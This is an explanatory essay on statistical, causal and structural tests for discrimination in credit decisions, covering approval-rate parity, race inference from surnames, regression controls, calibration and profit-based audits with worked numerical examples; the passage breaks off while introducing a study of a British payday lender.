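# Testing credit decisions for discrimination: statistical, causal and structural approaches to fairness in lending

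## How lenders decide, and three ways to ask whether they discriminate

Discrimination in lending means that members of some groups get less credit than others, or get it on worse terms, for reasons unrelated to their creditworthiness. *The Fairness of Credit Scoring Models* (Hurlin, Pérignon and Saurin, 2024) uses roughly this definition, and most economists would accept it. In the United States, the Fair Housing Act of 1968 forbids discrimination in home loans, and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) of 1974 forbids it in credit of every kind. A protected group is a group of people who share a characteristic, such as race or sex, on which the law forbids lenders to discriminate.

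When Congress passed these laws, a loan officer usually decided each application by personal judgement. Kumar, Hines and Dickerson (2022), in *Equalizing Credit Opportunity in Algorithms*, recall congressional testimony about lenders who refused a single woman a mortgage unless she found a male co-signer. Today lenders use statistical models to make much, and sometimes all, of the decision. They keep race and sex out of the models' inputs, yet approval rates and interest rates still differ between groups. Whether a given difference amounts to discrimination depends partly on what happens to an application between the day someone files it and the day the last instalment is due.

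### From the credit file to the last instalment

Suppose a woman applies online for a three-year personal loan. The lender requests her credit file from one or more of the three large US credit bureaus, Equifax, TransUnion and Experian. The bureaus compile the file from reports that other lenders send voluntarily, usually once a month, on what credit she uses, what she owes and whether she pays on time. The file also includes any bankruptcies, court judgments and liens from public records. Her application form gives the lender other details, such as her income and time with her current employer.

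Missing information in a credit file can make a borrower look riskier than she is. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which supervises many US banks, gives an example in *Scoring and Modeling* (2024), a chapter of its examiners' manual that dates from 2007. Some banks have not reported their customers' credit limits, and a scoring model may then use the highest balance a customer has ever owed in place of the missing limit. If a woman owes $900 on a card with a $5,000 limit and has never owed more than $1,000, she is using 18% of her limit, but the model would calculate 90%. Her score would fall even though neither she nor the lender considering her application had done anything wrong.

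The lender then scores the applicant. To build a scoring model, an analyst collects past accounts, normally at least 1,000 that went well and 1,000 that went badly, along with about 750 refused applications. The analyst then looks for the characteristics that best separate good accounts from bad ones and assigns points to each possible answer. An applicant's points add up to her score. The best-known American score, FICO, runs from 300 to 850 in its classic version. It only ranks people by how likely they are to fall seriously behind on a debt within 24 months. The share of borrowers with a score of, say, 680 who default differs from bank to bank, so each lender has to work out the default rate at each score for its own customers.

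Many lenders now use machine learning for this step. According to *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, financial firms feed these models credit reports and transaction histories. For people without a credit score, they also use records of rent and utility payments. These applicants often have a thin file, a credit record with too little history to predict repayment well.

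The lender then compares the score with a cut-off, approving applicants who score at or above it and refusing the rest. A lower cut-off brings in more customers and more defaults, so managers weigh the extra revenue against the extra losses when they set it. Some lenders also have an employee review applications by hand when the score falls within a certain band. Fair-lending examiners have reason to watch these close cases, because an employee can help some applicants explain a problem in their credit record without offering others the same help.

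Lenders usually charge higher interest rates to approved applicants who are more likely to default. For example, if a lender makes ten one-year loans of $1,000 and one borrower defaults, it must collect $1,111 from each of the other nine to recover its $10,000. That is an interest rate of 11.1%, assuming that the lender has no costs of its own and that defaulters repay nothing. If four borrowers default, the remaining six must pay $1,667 each, a rate of 66.7%. Few people would want such a loan, so the lender may well prefer to refuse the whole group.

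*Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) studied a US online lending platform where software alone approves and prices loans. The platform aimed for a higher return on riskier loans. Across 79,251 three-year loans from 2019, borrowers paid an average annual rate of 19.6%, and 11.3% of them defaulted.

### Whose repayment the lender sees

Those default figures cover only people who got a loan. A refused applicant has nothing to repay, so the lender never learns whether she would have repaid. Researchers call this problem selective labels because they observe repayment, the "label" that a model learns to predict, only for approved applicants.

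The gap can be large. *Hidden Tails* (2026) uses the public records of LendingClub, an online lender, for 2012. Of 390,644 applications, 53,367 led to loans, and 8,644 of those loans ended in default. The default rate was therefore 16%, but only among the 14% of applications that led to loans. From these records alone, the rate for the whole pool could have been anywhere from 2%, if every refused applicant would have repaid, to 89%, if every one would have defaulted. The records of refused applications and issued loans are also not quite comparable, because a refused application shows the sum requested, while an issued loan may show a smaller sum set by the credit department.

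The data shrink further when approved applicants don't take the loan. At the platform Coots and colleagues studied, only 14.7% of approved applicants in a later sample (2021 to 2023) took it.

Lenders traditionally use what the FDIC chapter calls reject inferencing, in which the analyst assumes how refused applicants would have behaved and adds them to the data as good or bad accounts. The result is only as sound as the assumptions. Statisticians have a more principled method, but it needs a characteristic that helps to predict repayment but had no influence of its own on who got a loan. Bücker (2026), in *The price of a weak shadow variable*, reanalysed a published credit-scoring study and a second, much larger case and found no usable characteristic in either. Bücker argues that this was bound to happen, because lenders use whatever predicts repayment to decide who gets a loan, and a characteristic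 used that way no longer meets the method's requirement.

The direct solution is to lend to every applicant for a while. *Inclusive FinTech Lending via Contrastive Learning and Domain Adaptation* (2023) describes a platform that approved every application for three weeks, although it had historically approved only 37% of first-time applications. The resulting repayment records were not limited to borrowers the lender had selected. But the experiment also meant lending to many people the platform would normally have rejected, and according to the FDIC chapter, this approach is too costly for a bank to adopt merely to improve its model.

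### Refusal, price and discouragement

The ECOA covers "any aspect of a credit transaction", not only refusals. A lender can approve two equally risky applicants but charge one more or give one a lower credit limit. It can also discourage people from applying. The FDIC's *Fair Lending Laws and Regulations* (2024) gives the example of a lending officer who told a customer that the bank did not like making mortgages to Native Americans but had to comply with the law. The remark itself was a violation, even if the bank then treated every application alike.

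The Federal Reserve Board wrote the rule against discouragement in 1975 to protect people from discriminatory acts "occurring before an application is initiated", according to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026). The Bureau (CFPB) took over the ECOA's rules from the Board in 2011.

Discouragement is hard to detect when testing a lender from its own records, because the people it drives away leave no file. It can even narrow the recorded gap in approval rates. Suppose a bank would approve 70 of 100 white applicants and 50 of 100 Black applicants. If staff discourage 30 of the 50 Black people the bank would have refused, and those 30 never apply, the bank approves 50 of the remaining 70, or 71%. The gap has vanished from the records, but the bank lends to no more Black people than before.

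American law distinguishes two kinds of discrimination. One, disparate treatment, is treating an applicant differently because of a protected characteristic, whether or not the lender acted out of prejudice. In one FDIC example, a lender let a non-minority couple show that a damaging entry in their credit report was wrong, then gave them the loan. The same lender refused a minority couple because of adverse information in their report without discussing it with them.

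Disparate impact occurs when a neutral practice disproportionately harms a protected group without sufficient justification. The FDIC's example is a bank that makes no home loans under $60,000. This minimum disproportionately excludes minority applicants because of their incomes or the value of houses where they live. Both concepts have long shaped how people test lenders, although the CFPB ruled in April 2026 that the ECOA does not authorise disparate-impact claims.

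### Statistical, causal and structural questions

Five letters are enough to describe the process. They are the usual notation for such decisions, with small variations, as in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026), whose examples include loan requests.

| Letter | Meaning | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|
| G | the applicant's group | often nobody at the lender |
| X | the file: credit record and application | the lender |
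| S | the risk score, computed from X | the lender |
| D | the decision: 1 for approval, 0 for refusal | lender and applicant |
| Y | repayment: 1 if the person repays, 0 if not | the lender, and only for loans it made |

The score is a function of the file, S = f(X). If higher scores mean safer borrowers, the lender sets D = 1 when S is at or above a cut-off τ (S ≥ τ) and D = 0 otherwise. G appears in neither formula. Outside mortgages, US rules generally forbid lenders from asking about race or sex, so auditors often have to estimate G. In the data that Coots and colleagues used, the platform had inferred each person's likely race and gender from names and other indirect information.

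The statistical question is how D, S and Y differ between values of G. In the consumer loan data used in *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021), people from disadvantaged regions filed 21.7% of all applications but only 19.7% of those the lender funded, so their applications were funded at about 89% of the rate of everyone else's. Region is not a protected characteristic, but the comparison works the same way for race or sex. Anyone with the right data can calculate this figure, but it doesn't show why the rates differ. An auditor who suspects that the two groups carried different risks will also want to compare S and Y.

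The causal question is whether D would have been different if G had been different, and by what route. Kumar and colleagues ask whether a lender that refused a Black applicant would have approved this person if he or she had been white. This can mean either that the lender receives exactly the same file from a white applicant, or that the applicant had been white all along, perhaps with a different job, address and file. When software decides from X alone, the answer to the first version is always no. Coots and colleagues note that an audit that adjusts for everything in such a model will correctly find that race had no further effect, but that the lender may still be misjudging the risk of a whole group. Much of the argument about causal tests is about which version matters.

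The structural question is how X came to differ with G in the first place. Lenders once marked out neighbourhoods where they would not lend because people of colour lived there, a practice known as redlining. A family that could not get a mortgage for that reason might have rented instead. Traditional credit reports don't record rent, so decades of punctual payment would have added nothing to the family's file. A bank that now refuses one of the children for having a thin file applies the same rule to everybody, and may never have redlined anyone. An explanation of that refusal has to include the earlier lenders and the credit bureaus' reporting practices as well as the bank's cut-off.

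### A lender with two bands

Real loan records mix all these complications together, so an invented lender with round numbers is easier to follow. It receives 1,000 applications from group A and 1,000 from group B. Its score sorts applicants into a high band and a low band, with 700 of the A applicants and 400 of the B applicants in the high band. In both groups, 90% of applicants in the high band and 60% of those in the low band would repay a loan. The lender approves only the high band, and everyone it approves takes the loan.

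| Group and band | Applicants | Would repay | Would default | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, high | 700 | 630 | 70 | approve |
| A, low | 300 | 180 | 120 | refuse |
| B, high | 400 | 360 | 40 | approve |
| B, low | 600 | 360 | 240 | refuse |

The lender has an ordinary commercial reason for its rule. The risks are the same as in the ten-loan example, so the lender would need to charge 11.1% interest to break even on the high band and 66.7% on the low band. The rule does not use G, and each band carries the same risk in both groups. But the groups have different numbers of members in each band, so 810 people in group A would repay, compared with 720 in group B.

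In this invented example, we know whether each of the 2,000 applicants would repay, including the 900 the lender refuses. A real lender could fill in the repayment columns only for the two rows of approved applicants.

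## Comparing approval rates

The lender with two bands approves 700 of its 1,000 applicants from group A and 400 of its 1,000 from group B. Comparing these approval rates is a natural first test because it includes the applicants the lender refused and doesn't require waiting to see who repays.

### Demographic parity

Demographic parity is the criterion that a lender approves every group at the same rate:

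P(D = 1 | G = A) = P(D = 1 | G = B)

The left side is the probability of approval for an applicant from group A, and the right side is the probability for an applicant from group B. The two-band lender fails because its approval rate is 0.70 for group A and 0.40 for group B. Testers often express the gap as an adverse impact ratio, which is one group's approval rate divided by the comparison group's. Here it is 0.40/0.70, or about 0.57.

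Since 1978, US employment regulators' guidelines have generally treated a ratio below four-fifths as evidence of adverse impact in hiring. Compliance teams at lenders also calculate ratios, but *The Fair Lending Model* (2026), which draws on 35 interviews, found that the details of testing vary widely from firm to firm.

The ratio depends on where the lender sets its cut-off. If the two-band lender approved everybody, the ratio would rise to 1 even if its scores stayed the same. The standardised mean difference does not depend on the cut-off because it compares the scores themselves. It is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely scores are spread. If the lender scores each applicant by the share of their band who would repay, 0.9 or 0.6, group A averages 0.81 and group B 0.72. The standard deviation across all 2,000 applicants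 is 0.149, so B's average is 0.60 standard deviations below A's.

Chance also produces gaps, especially at small lenders. Hurlin and colleagues therefore propose replacing rules of thumb with a formal test. For demographic parity, this is the chi-squared test. If group and decision were unrelated, the two-band lender would approve about 550 applicants from each group and refuse 450. The tester takes the difference between each actual count and the expected one, squares it, divides by the expected count and adds up the four results. The total is 182, and by chance alone it would exceed 3.84 only one time in 20. A lender that approved 7 of 10 applicants from group A and 4 of 10 from group B would have the same ratio of 0.57, but a total of only 1.8, which is below that threshold. With a million applicants from each group, approval rates of 70% and 69.8% give a total of 9.5. That gap is almost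 certainly not due to chance, but it is tiny, so a tester needs to look at the size of a gap as well as its statistical significance.

### What equal rates would require

Suppose the two-band lender reaches parity by approving 300 of the low-band applicants in group B, so that it now approves 700 people from each group. Of the 700 in group B, 540 would repay, so the repayment rate among B's approved applicants falls from 90% to 77.1%, and the lender's break-even interest rate on their loans rises from 11.1% to 29.6%. Of the 300 newly approved applicants, 180 repay and 120 default. Hurlin and colleagues warn that a default is likely to harm a borrower far more than a refusal would have.

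The lender also still refuses all 300 low-band applicants in group A, although they carry the same risk as the 300 it has just approved in group B. It has equalized the two groups' approval rates by applying different rules to applicants depending on their group.

Parity in approval rates does not guarantee that group B gains anything. The lender could reach it by refusing 300 high-band applicants from group A, without changing the outcome for anyone in group B. It could also choose 700 people from group B by lottery, but only about 504 of them would repay. Both policies satisfy the criterion because it constrains only how many people a lender approves in each group, not which ones.

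An obvious refinement is to compare applicants who pose similar risks. Conditional parity requires equal approval rates within each risk class c:

P(D = 1 | G = A, C = c) = P(D = 1 | G = B, C = c)

If the classes are the two bands, the lender passes, because it approves everyone in the high band and nobody in the low band, whatever their group. The same decisions that gave a ratio of 0.57 now show no gap, so the conclusion depends largely on whether the bands are a fair basis for comparison.

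Conditional parity can even disadvantage the group the law is meant to protect. Hurlin and colleagues give the example of car insurance. Women have fewer severe accidents than men with the same driving history, so an insurer that charges both the same price overcharges women.

Hurlin and colleagues tried their tests on credit scoring models built from the records of retail borrowers. The tests detected unfairness when the models used gender as an input. Without it, most models passed, but some highly non-linear ones still failed, and the settings analysts chose when training a model strongly affected the results. A model can still pick up gender through other inputs, such as income, sector and employment history, which may each reveal little about it but together act as a proxy, or stand-in, for it.

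To find the inputs responsible for a failed test, Hurlin and colleagues give every applicant the same value for one input and run the test again. They might set everyone's age to 25, then to 26, and so on up to 62. If the model passes at any of these values, age is a possible source of the problem. Some of the inputs they found this way were only weakly correlated with gender, so a tester who looked only for inputs that differ between men and women would have missed them.

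### When nobody has recorded race

All of these tests need to know each applicant's group. US mortgage lenders have to report it under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act (HMDA). For other loans, the standard way to estimate race is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). It starts with the racial mix of people who share the applicant's surname, then adjusts it for where the applicant lives:

P(r | s, g) = P(r | s) P(g | r) / Σ P(r′ | s) P(g | r′)

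Here r is a race, s a surname and g a neighbourhood, and the sum runs over all races. For example, an applicant might have a surname whose bearers are 60% Black and 40% white, and live in a neighbourhood that is home to one in every 10,000 Black Americans and three in every 10,000 white Americans. Including the neighbourhood lowers the probability that the applicant is Black from 60% to (0.6 × 1) / (0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 3), or 33%.

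The formula assumes that surname and address are unrelated among people of the same race. This is not quite true, since relatives often live near one another. The errors also correlate with wealth, which is a more serious problem for a test of lending. According to *STRATA* (2025), BISG misclassifies the race of 15.1% of Florida voters and often classifies minority residents of affluent neighbourhoods as white. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (Xin, Hooker and Huang, 2026) used a version that also includes first names, which classified 140,072 of 433,825 Black voters in North Carolina, nearly a third, as white.

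Even random errors in inferring applicants' groups distort the gap in approval rates. Suppose a tester uses names and addresses to sort the two-band lender's applicants into two pools of 1,000. The first pool is 80% B and the second is 20% B, and the members of each group in both pools are typical of that group. The lender then approves 46% of the first pool and 64% of the second. The tester's conclusion depends on the method used to analyze these rates.

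| Method | Approval rate, A | Approval rate, B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use true groups | 70% | 40% | 0.57 |
| Give everyone the likelier label | 64% | 46% | 0.72 |
| Count each person as part A, part B | 60.4% | 49.6% | 0.82 |
| Fit a line through the probabilities | 70% | 40% | 0.57 |

Splitting each applicant between racial groups according to estimated probabilities gives the worst estimate here, and would even put the lender above the four-fifths threshold. *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (2023) explains that the standard estimates are biased unless approval is unrelated to race among people with the same surname, address and other recorded characteristics. Assuming this would rule out much of the gap that the tester wants to measure.

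The last method in the table fits a line to approval rates, which fall by 18 points as the probability of belonging to group B rises from 20% to 80%. Extending the line to 0% and 100% gives the true gap of 30 points. Three researchers at the company Stratyfy tested this approach on 54,248 mortgage applications from Los Angeles in *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* (Fisher, Lesnik and Schäfer, 2025). The true ratio of Black to white approval rates was 86.9%, and the common methods all gave a ratio closer to parity. Counting in fractions was typically off by 10.6 percentage points, while the fitted line, with population figures adjusted for income, was off by 2.2. The public records contain no surnames, so the researchers drew them at random to match each applicant's recorded race. This suited their method, which assumes that a name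 affects approval only through race.

The method can fail when its assumption is false. If the 200 B applicants in the second pool, who live in mostly A neighbourhoods, are all in the high band, the lender approves 34% of the first pool and 76% of the second. Using labels would then overstate the gap, at 42 points, and using the fitted line would overstate it further, at 70.

In real data, errors in inferred race can make a gap look larger or smaller than it is. Xin and colleagues matched the North Carolina voters to local car insurance prices for a standard driver. Black voters faced premiums $2.66 a month higher than white voters did, based on self-reported race. Random mislabelling would have cut this gap to $1.71, but using inferred race raised it to $3.42 because the errors were correlated with neighbourhood. The inferred gap for Hispanic voters was slightly too small. *Regulatory Arbitrage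 or Random Errors?* (Greenwald, Howell and colleagues, 2024) found that errors in BISG cut the measured racial gap in small-business loan approvals by 43%. A gap based on inferred race therefore needs a wide margin for error, and a tester can't assume that the true gap is larger.

### Comparing applicants with similar files

Conditional parity becomes unwieldy when there are many risk factors, because soon hardly any two applicants fall into the same class. Testers then use regression. In its simplest form, they fit

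D = a + bG + cX + e

where G is 1 for group B and 0 for group A, X contains the risk factors, or controls, and e is whatever the equation leaves unexplained. The number b is the gap in approval between applicants with the same X. For the two-band lender, b is −0.30 without controls and zero once X includes the band.

A regression can control only for variables in the tester's data. A mortgage lender may look at an applicant's savings or how long she has been in her job. If group B has less savings and the tester's data leave savings out, b will include the effect of savings and make the lender look more discriminatory than it is.

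Adding controls can also hide discrimination. Suppose that 150 of group B's applicants are in the low band only because an earlier lender overcharged them and they fell behind on their payments. Without that history, the two-band lender would have approved 550 people from group B, and the raw gap would have been 15 points. A regression that controls for the band shows no gap in either case. That may be the right result for judging the present lender's conduct, but it leaves out the half of group B's gap that came from the earlier overcharging. Causal tests separate the gap into direct and indirect effects.

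Sometimes the lender influences a variable that the regression controls for. If staff help white applicants document all their income but leave other applicants to manage alone, the others will have less income on file. A regression that controls for recorded income will then treat the effect of unequal help as a difference in risk.

Adding controls can also reverse a gap, which is called Simpson's paradox. For example, a second lender might approve small loans more readily than large ones.

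| | A: applied | A: approved | B: applied | B: approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small loans | 200 | 180 (90%) | 800 | 640 (80%) |
| Large loans | 800 | 400 (50%) | 200 | 80 (40%) |
| All loans | 1,000 | 580 (58%) | 1,000 | 720 (72%) |

Group B's approval rate is 14 percentage points higher overall but 10 points lower within each loan size. Its overall rate is higher because most of its members apply for small loans, which are easier to get. If they wanted small loans, the comparison within each size is more informative. But if staff talked them out of applying for large ones, loan size is partly a result of how the lender treated them, and controlling for it hides the effect of that treatment. The table is the same in both cases, so a tester has to find out why people applied for the sizes they did.

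In *Shapley values and fairness*, Giudici and Neelakantan trained a machine-learning model to predict refusals among 157,269 mortgage applications made in New York in 2017, and measured how much each input contributed to its predictions. Race accounted for 3% of the total, the least of any input. When they trained a model only on loans above the median size, race accounted for 91%. They call this Simpson's paradox, although no association reversed direction. Their data had no credit scores, so race may have stood in for differences in credit history.

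### What American mortgage records show

For years, the main weakness of research on HMDA data was the lack of credit scores. Lenders began reporting them in 2018, along with each applicant's debt payments relative to income and the loan's size relative to the property's value. *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* (Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo, 2025) uses the confidential version of these records. The 2024 working paper of the same title, which presents the results in detail, covers nearly 9 million applications for standard 30-year mortgages from 2018 and 2019.

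Lenders refused 18% of Black applicants and 8% of white applicants. The adverse impact ratio was 0.82/0.92, or 0.89, which would pass the four-fifths rule even though lenders refused Black applicants more than twice as often. Approval ratios tend to make disparities look small when lenders approve most applicants. Black applicants also had credit scores more than 40 points lower on average.

Lenders run most mortgage applications through underwriting software from government-backed institutions such as Fannie Mae, which buys home loans from lenders. The software recommends whether to approve a loan and is not allowed to use race or neighbourhood. A human underwriter can overrule it. The records include the software's recommendation for each application, so Bhutta and colleagues could compare it with the lender's decision.

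| Applicants compared | Black–white gap in refusals | Hispanic–white gap in refusals |
|---|---|---|
| All | 9 points | 3.1 points |
| Same software recommendation | 4.3 points | 2 points |
| Same recommendation, similar file, same lender | 2 points | 1 point |

If lenders had followed the software, the Black–white gap would still have been about 9 points. The last row of the table adds controls for credit score, debt, income, loan size, county, month and other factors. An influential 1996 study by Munnell and co-authors, which also used detailed files, found a remaining gap of about 8 points for Black and Hispanic applicants in the early 1990s. Bhutta and colleagues attribute most of the improvement since then to better compliance with the law.

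The researchers then asked whether the remaining 2 points reflected discrimination or risk factors missing from their data. To check, they examined the software's recommendations. With the same controls, the software was still 1.5 points less likely to recommend Black applicants for approval. It had no data on race, so this difference must have come from something missing from the researchers' data, such as savings. The difference was close to zero for Hispanic and Asian applicants, so it explains little of their remaining gaps.

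Bhutta and colleagues also rated the strictness of the 100 largest lenders by how often each refused white applicants with similar files. Stricter lenders had larger unexplained gaps, with a correlation of 0.63 for Black applicants, and the least strict had almost none. Loans from stricter lenders also went bad less often. This fits the idea that strict lenders apply tougher standards to everyone, such as for savings, and that minority applicants more often fall short. But lenders that often overrule the software also have more opportunities to treat minority applicants differently, and the correlation can't rule out that this contributes to the gaps.

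Other parts of the process show signs of unequal treatment. Lenders often attributed the unexplained refusals to incomplete applications or to information they could not verify, which may mean that staff gave some applicants less help. A survey of people who had obtained mortgages suggested that minority borrowers received poorer service. But minority borrowers were no more likely than white borrowers to report a higher income than the lender had recorded. Bhutta and colleagues also found no consistent sign that lenders discouraged minority borrowers from applying.

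Interest rates pose the same problem, since a higher rate may reflect higher risk. In *Consumer-lending discrimination in the FinTech Era*, Bartlett, Morse and colleagues (2022) avoided this by studying loans on which someone else carries the risk. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac guarantee lenders against default, for a fee that depends on the borrower's credit score and the size of the loan relative to the property's value. If two borrowers match on both, the lender has no credit-risk reason to charge them different rates. Bartlett and colleagues found that lenders often charged them different rates anyway, and that Black and Latino borrowers paid over $450 million a year more than borrowers of equivalent risk on these loans and on federally insured loans.

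The estimates changed between drafts. *Minority Borrowers Pay More, Even under Algorithmic Lending* (2019), the National Bureau of Economic Research's summary of an earlier draft, put the cost at $765 million a year. The gap on home purchase loans was 7.9 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point), or about $158 a year on a $200,000 loan. At fintech lenders, which process applications with algorithms, the gap was 5.3 basis points. In the 2022 version, fintech lenders had similar gaps to other lenders on loans guaranteed by Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac, and smaller gaps only on some federally insured loans.

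The draft also found that face-to-face lenders rejected minority applicants about 6% more often than comparable applicants, while algorithmic lenders showed no difference. The evidence on approvals is weaker than the evidence on prices. Bhutta and colleagues point out that the approval gaps of 7 to 10 percentage points in the published study do not account for credit scores. In their own data, the unexplained gaps were, if anything, larger at fintech lenders than at other lenders.

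The pricing result also leaves out discount points, which are upfront sums that borrowers can pay in return for a lower interest rate. In *Do Minorities Pay More for Mortgages?*, Bhutta and Hizmo (2020) used data on interest rates, points and fees together. They found that minority borrowers paid higher rates but fewer points, and that the two differences cancelled out. Lenders had offered everyone the same combinations of rates and points, but minority borrowers had chosen differently, perhaps because they had less cash available. However, according to National Mortgage Professional's *New HMDA Data Shows Racial Disparities In Mortgage Lending Persist*, a study of 2020 records found that Black borrowers paid $1,583 more than similar white borrowers on a conventional $200,000 loan, even with points included.

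### Why the raw gap still matters

The two-band lender has a large gap in raw approval rates even though it applies the same rule to everybody. The lender with small and large loans approves one group more often overall but less often for each kind of loan. Raw approval rates therefore can't establish discrimination or rule it out. A tester can use them to decide where to look further, for example by comparing files or checking scores against repayment and profit.

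There is still good reason to care about the raw gap itself. Controls account for about 7 points of the 9-percentage-point gap between Black and white refusal rates, but the applicants behind those 7 points were still refused a mortgage, and unequal access to mortgages may widen the gaps in home ownership and wealth. Bhutta and colleagues accept that the differences in risk stem at least partly from discrimination elsewhere, such as in the labour market. They conclude that tougher enforcement against lenders can do little to narrow the gap in refusals, and that improving applicants' credit records, including the quality of the data in them, might do more.

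A test that controls for the recommendation of underwriting software can miss the effect of changing the factors the software considers. In 2018 and 2019, Fannie Mae's software, like traditional credit reports, did not include rent payments. Fannie Mae has since added them. If this leads lenders to approve more Black applicants, the raw gap in approval rates will narrow, but the gap between applicants with the same software recommendation may not change.

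## Checking risk scores against repayment and profit

Once the loans have run for a while, a tester can compare the lender's predictions with how borrowers repaid. Even a careful comparison of approval rates can't show whether the lender judged its applicants' risk correctly.

### Calibration

A score is calibrated if people with the same score repay at the same rate, whatever their group:

P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = B) for every score s

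The two-band lender passes because, in both groups, 90% of people in the high band and 60% of those in the low band would repay. It passes even though it approves group B at only 0.57 times the rate of group A. Because of selective labels, a real tester could check only the high band.

When the score is a predicted probability, testers usually also check that it matches actual repayment, so that 90% of the people with a predicted 90% chance of repaying do repay. A calibration failure can harm borrowers directly. If 95% of group B's borrowers in the high score band repaid, compared with 90% of group A's, the lender would be treating group B's safer borrowers as though they were as risky as group A's, and probably overcharging them.

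### Why default rates mislead

Comparing default rates among borrowers, without using the scores, can give a misleading test of discrimination. The test assumes that if a lender demands more of group B, the members of B who get loans will be unusually safe and default less often. But a group's default rate is an average over everyone the lender approved, including people who cleared the cut-off by a wide margin. It therefore may not show whether the lender set a higher cut-off for B, even if the lender can estimate each applicant's chance of repaying perfectly.

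| Chance of repaying | Applicants from A | Applicants from B |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 700 | 100 |
| 85% | 100 | 300 |
| 75% | 200 | 600 |

If the lender approves everyone with at least an 85% chance of repaying, it makes 800 loans to group A and 400 to group B. About 50 borrowers default in each group, so the default rate is 6.25% in A and 12.5% in B. A tester who compared these rates would conclude that the lender had held group B to a lower standard, although it used the same cut-off for both groups.

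Now suppose the lender lowers the cut-off to 75% for group A only. Group A's default rate rises to 10%, while group B's stays at 12.5%. The lender now openly holds B to a stricter standard, but the tester would still conclude that the lender favours B.

Economists call this problem inframarginality, because the comparison includes people well inside the margin between approval and refusal. The comparison can mislead in either direction. *A simple, statistically robust test of discrimination* (Gaebler and Goel, 2025) gives the example of a bank that lends to everyone who is at least 50% likely to repay. Among those who get loans, 71% repay in one group and 64% in the other, only because the first group has more members far above the cut-off.

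### Becker's profit test

In the 1950s, the economist Gary Becker proposed looking at success rates. His argument concerns marginal borrowers, the ones a lender only just approves. In the example, these borrowers have an 85% chance of repaying in both groups when the lender uses one cut-off. When it uses a different cut-off for each group, they have a 75% chance in group A and an 85% chance in group B, which reveals the double standard. But marginal borrowers usually can't be identified from loan records.

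Comparing profits avoids this problem when a lender adjusts its interest rates to risk. Suppose a break-even lender, like the one in the ten-loan example, makes one-year loans of $1,000. It must charge 5.3% to someone with a 95% chance of repaying and 33.3% to someone with a 75% chance. Its average profit is then zero in every group, whatever the mix of safe and risky borrowers. If it mistakenly treats group B borrowers with an 85% chance of repaying as if they had a 75% chance, and charges them 33.3%, it collects an average of $1,133 per loan, and the $133 profit shows that it overcharged them.

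The argument depends on the lender seeking the same expected return on every loan. If it charged everyone 33.3%, it would earn more from the safer group despite treating everyone the same, and inframarginality would again be a problem. A milder version of this problem arises if the lender dislikes risk and seeks a higher return on riskier loans.

### An audit of 79,251 loans

Coots and colleagues applied the profit test to the online platform where software sets every price. They had each borrower's monthly repayments and all the variables in the platform's underwriting model. For each group, they added up the repayments month by month, as if the group had taken out a single loan, and calculated that loan's internal rate of return, the annual discount rate at which the repayments' present value equals the amount the lender paid out.

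| Group | Average interest rate | Default rate | Annual return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 20.2% | 13.4% | 7.7% |
| White | 19.4% | 10.7% | 8.3–8.8% |
| Hispanic | 20.3% | 12.4% | 8.3–8.8% |
| Asian | 19.1% | 10.6% | 8.3–8.8% |
| Men | 19.7% | 11.8% | 8.3% |
| Women | 19.6% | 10.5% | 9.1% |

Relative to risk, the platform's prices favoured Black borrowers over other racial groups and men over women, although the interest rates alone would suggest otherwise. Black borrowers paid higher rates than white borrowers, but the difference was too small to cover their higher default rate. Women paid almost the same rates as men even though they defaulted less often.

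The researchers considered three explanations for the lower profits on loans to Black borrowers and men. One was that the platform aimed for higher returns on riskier loans. But this should have made loans to these borrowers slightly more profitable, because they were among the riskiest groups and the platform's target returns for them were among the highest.

Men and Black applicants might also have been more likely to turn down poor offers, which would make the loans they took relatively cheap. Coots and colleagues used applications from 2021 to 2023 to predict what the platform would have earned if every approved applicant had taken the loan they first requested. The same groups were still less profitable.

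The third explanation was that the platform's risk score was miscalibrated. The platform withheld the score, so the researchers built their own from the same variables, leaving out race and sex, as the platform had to. Their model underestimated how often Black borrowers would default and slightly overestimated how often women would. The platform's interest rates supported this finding. Among borrowers charged the same rate, whom the platform had presumably judged about equally risky, Black borrowers defaulted more often than white borrowers, and women less often than men.

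When the researchers added race and sex to their model, its predictions matched actual default rates in every group, but its ability to rank borrowers hardly changed. A common measure of ranking ability is the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen borrower who repays as safer than a randomly chosen one who defaults. The model's AUC was 0.665 without race and sex and 0.667 with them, where random guessing would score 0.5. A model can put people in nearly the right order while misjudging the level of risk in a whole group, so a lender that monitors only AUC could easily miss a calibration problem.

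Coots and colleagues estimate that switching to the second model would lower the platform's approval rates by about 3 percentage points for Black applicants and half a point for men. Approval rates would rise by about 1 point for other racial groups and 1.5 points for women. Average interest rates would rise by 0.8 points for Black borrowers and 0.3 points for men. US law does not allow the platform to make this correction, because it would use race and sex in a way that is prohibited for lenders.

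The cause of the miscalibration remains unknown. Groups may differ in something no lender records, such as whether relatives can help with a payment after a bad month. The researchers also suspect that using inferred race made the racial gaps look smaller than they were.

The test's most important limitation is that it covers only loans the platform made. Suppose the two-band lender turned away 200 of the 400 high-band applicants from group B at random. The other 200 would still repay at a rate of 90% and pay the same price as group A, so profits would match exactly. The lender would have refused 200 good borrowers because of their group, and a profit test would not detect it. The audit is therefore evidence about the platform's prices, but not about whether it refused the right people.

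### Finding the borrowers at the margin

To test refusals, a researcher needs to know what would have happened if the lender had been a little stricter or more lenient. *Measuring Bias in Consumer Lending* (Dobbie, Liberman and colleagues, 2021) studies a British lender whose procedures made it possible to find out. The lender made small, short-term loans, averaging about £290, at annual interest rates of over 600%. A rota assigned each new applicant in a branch to one of the loan examiners on duty, effectively at random, although foreign-born applicants saw only examiners of their own background. The examiner could approve or refuse the loan but could not set its price or size.

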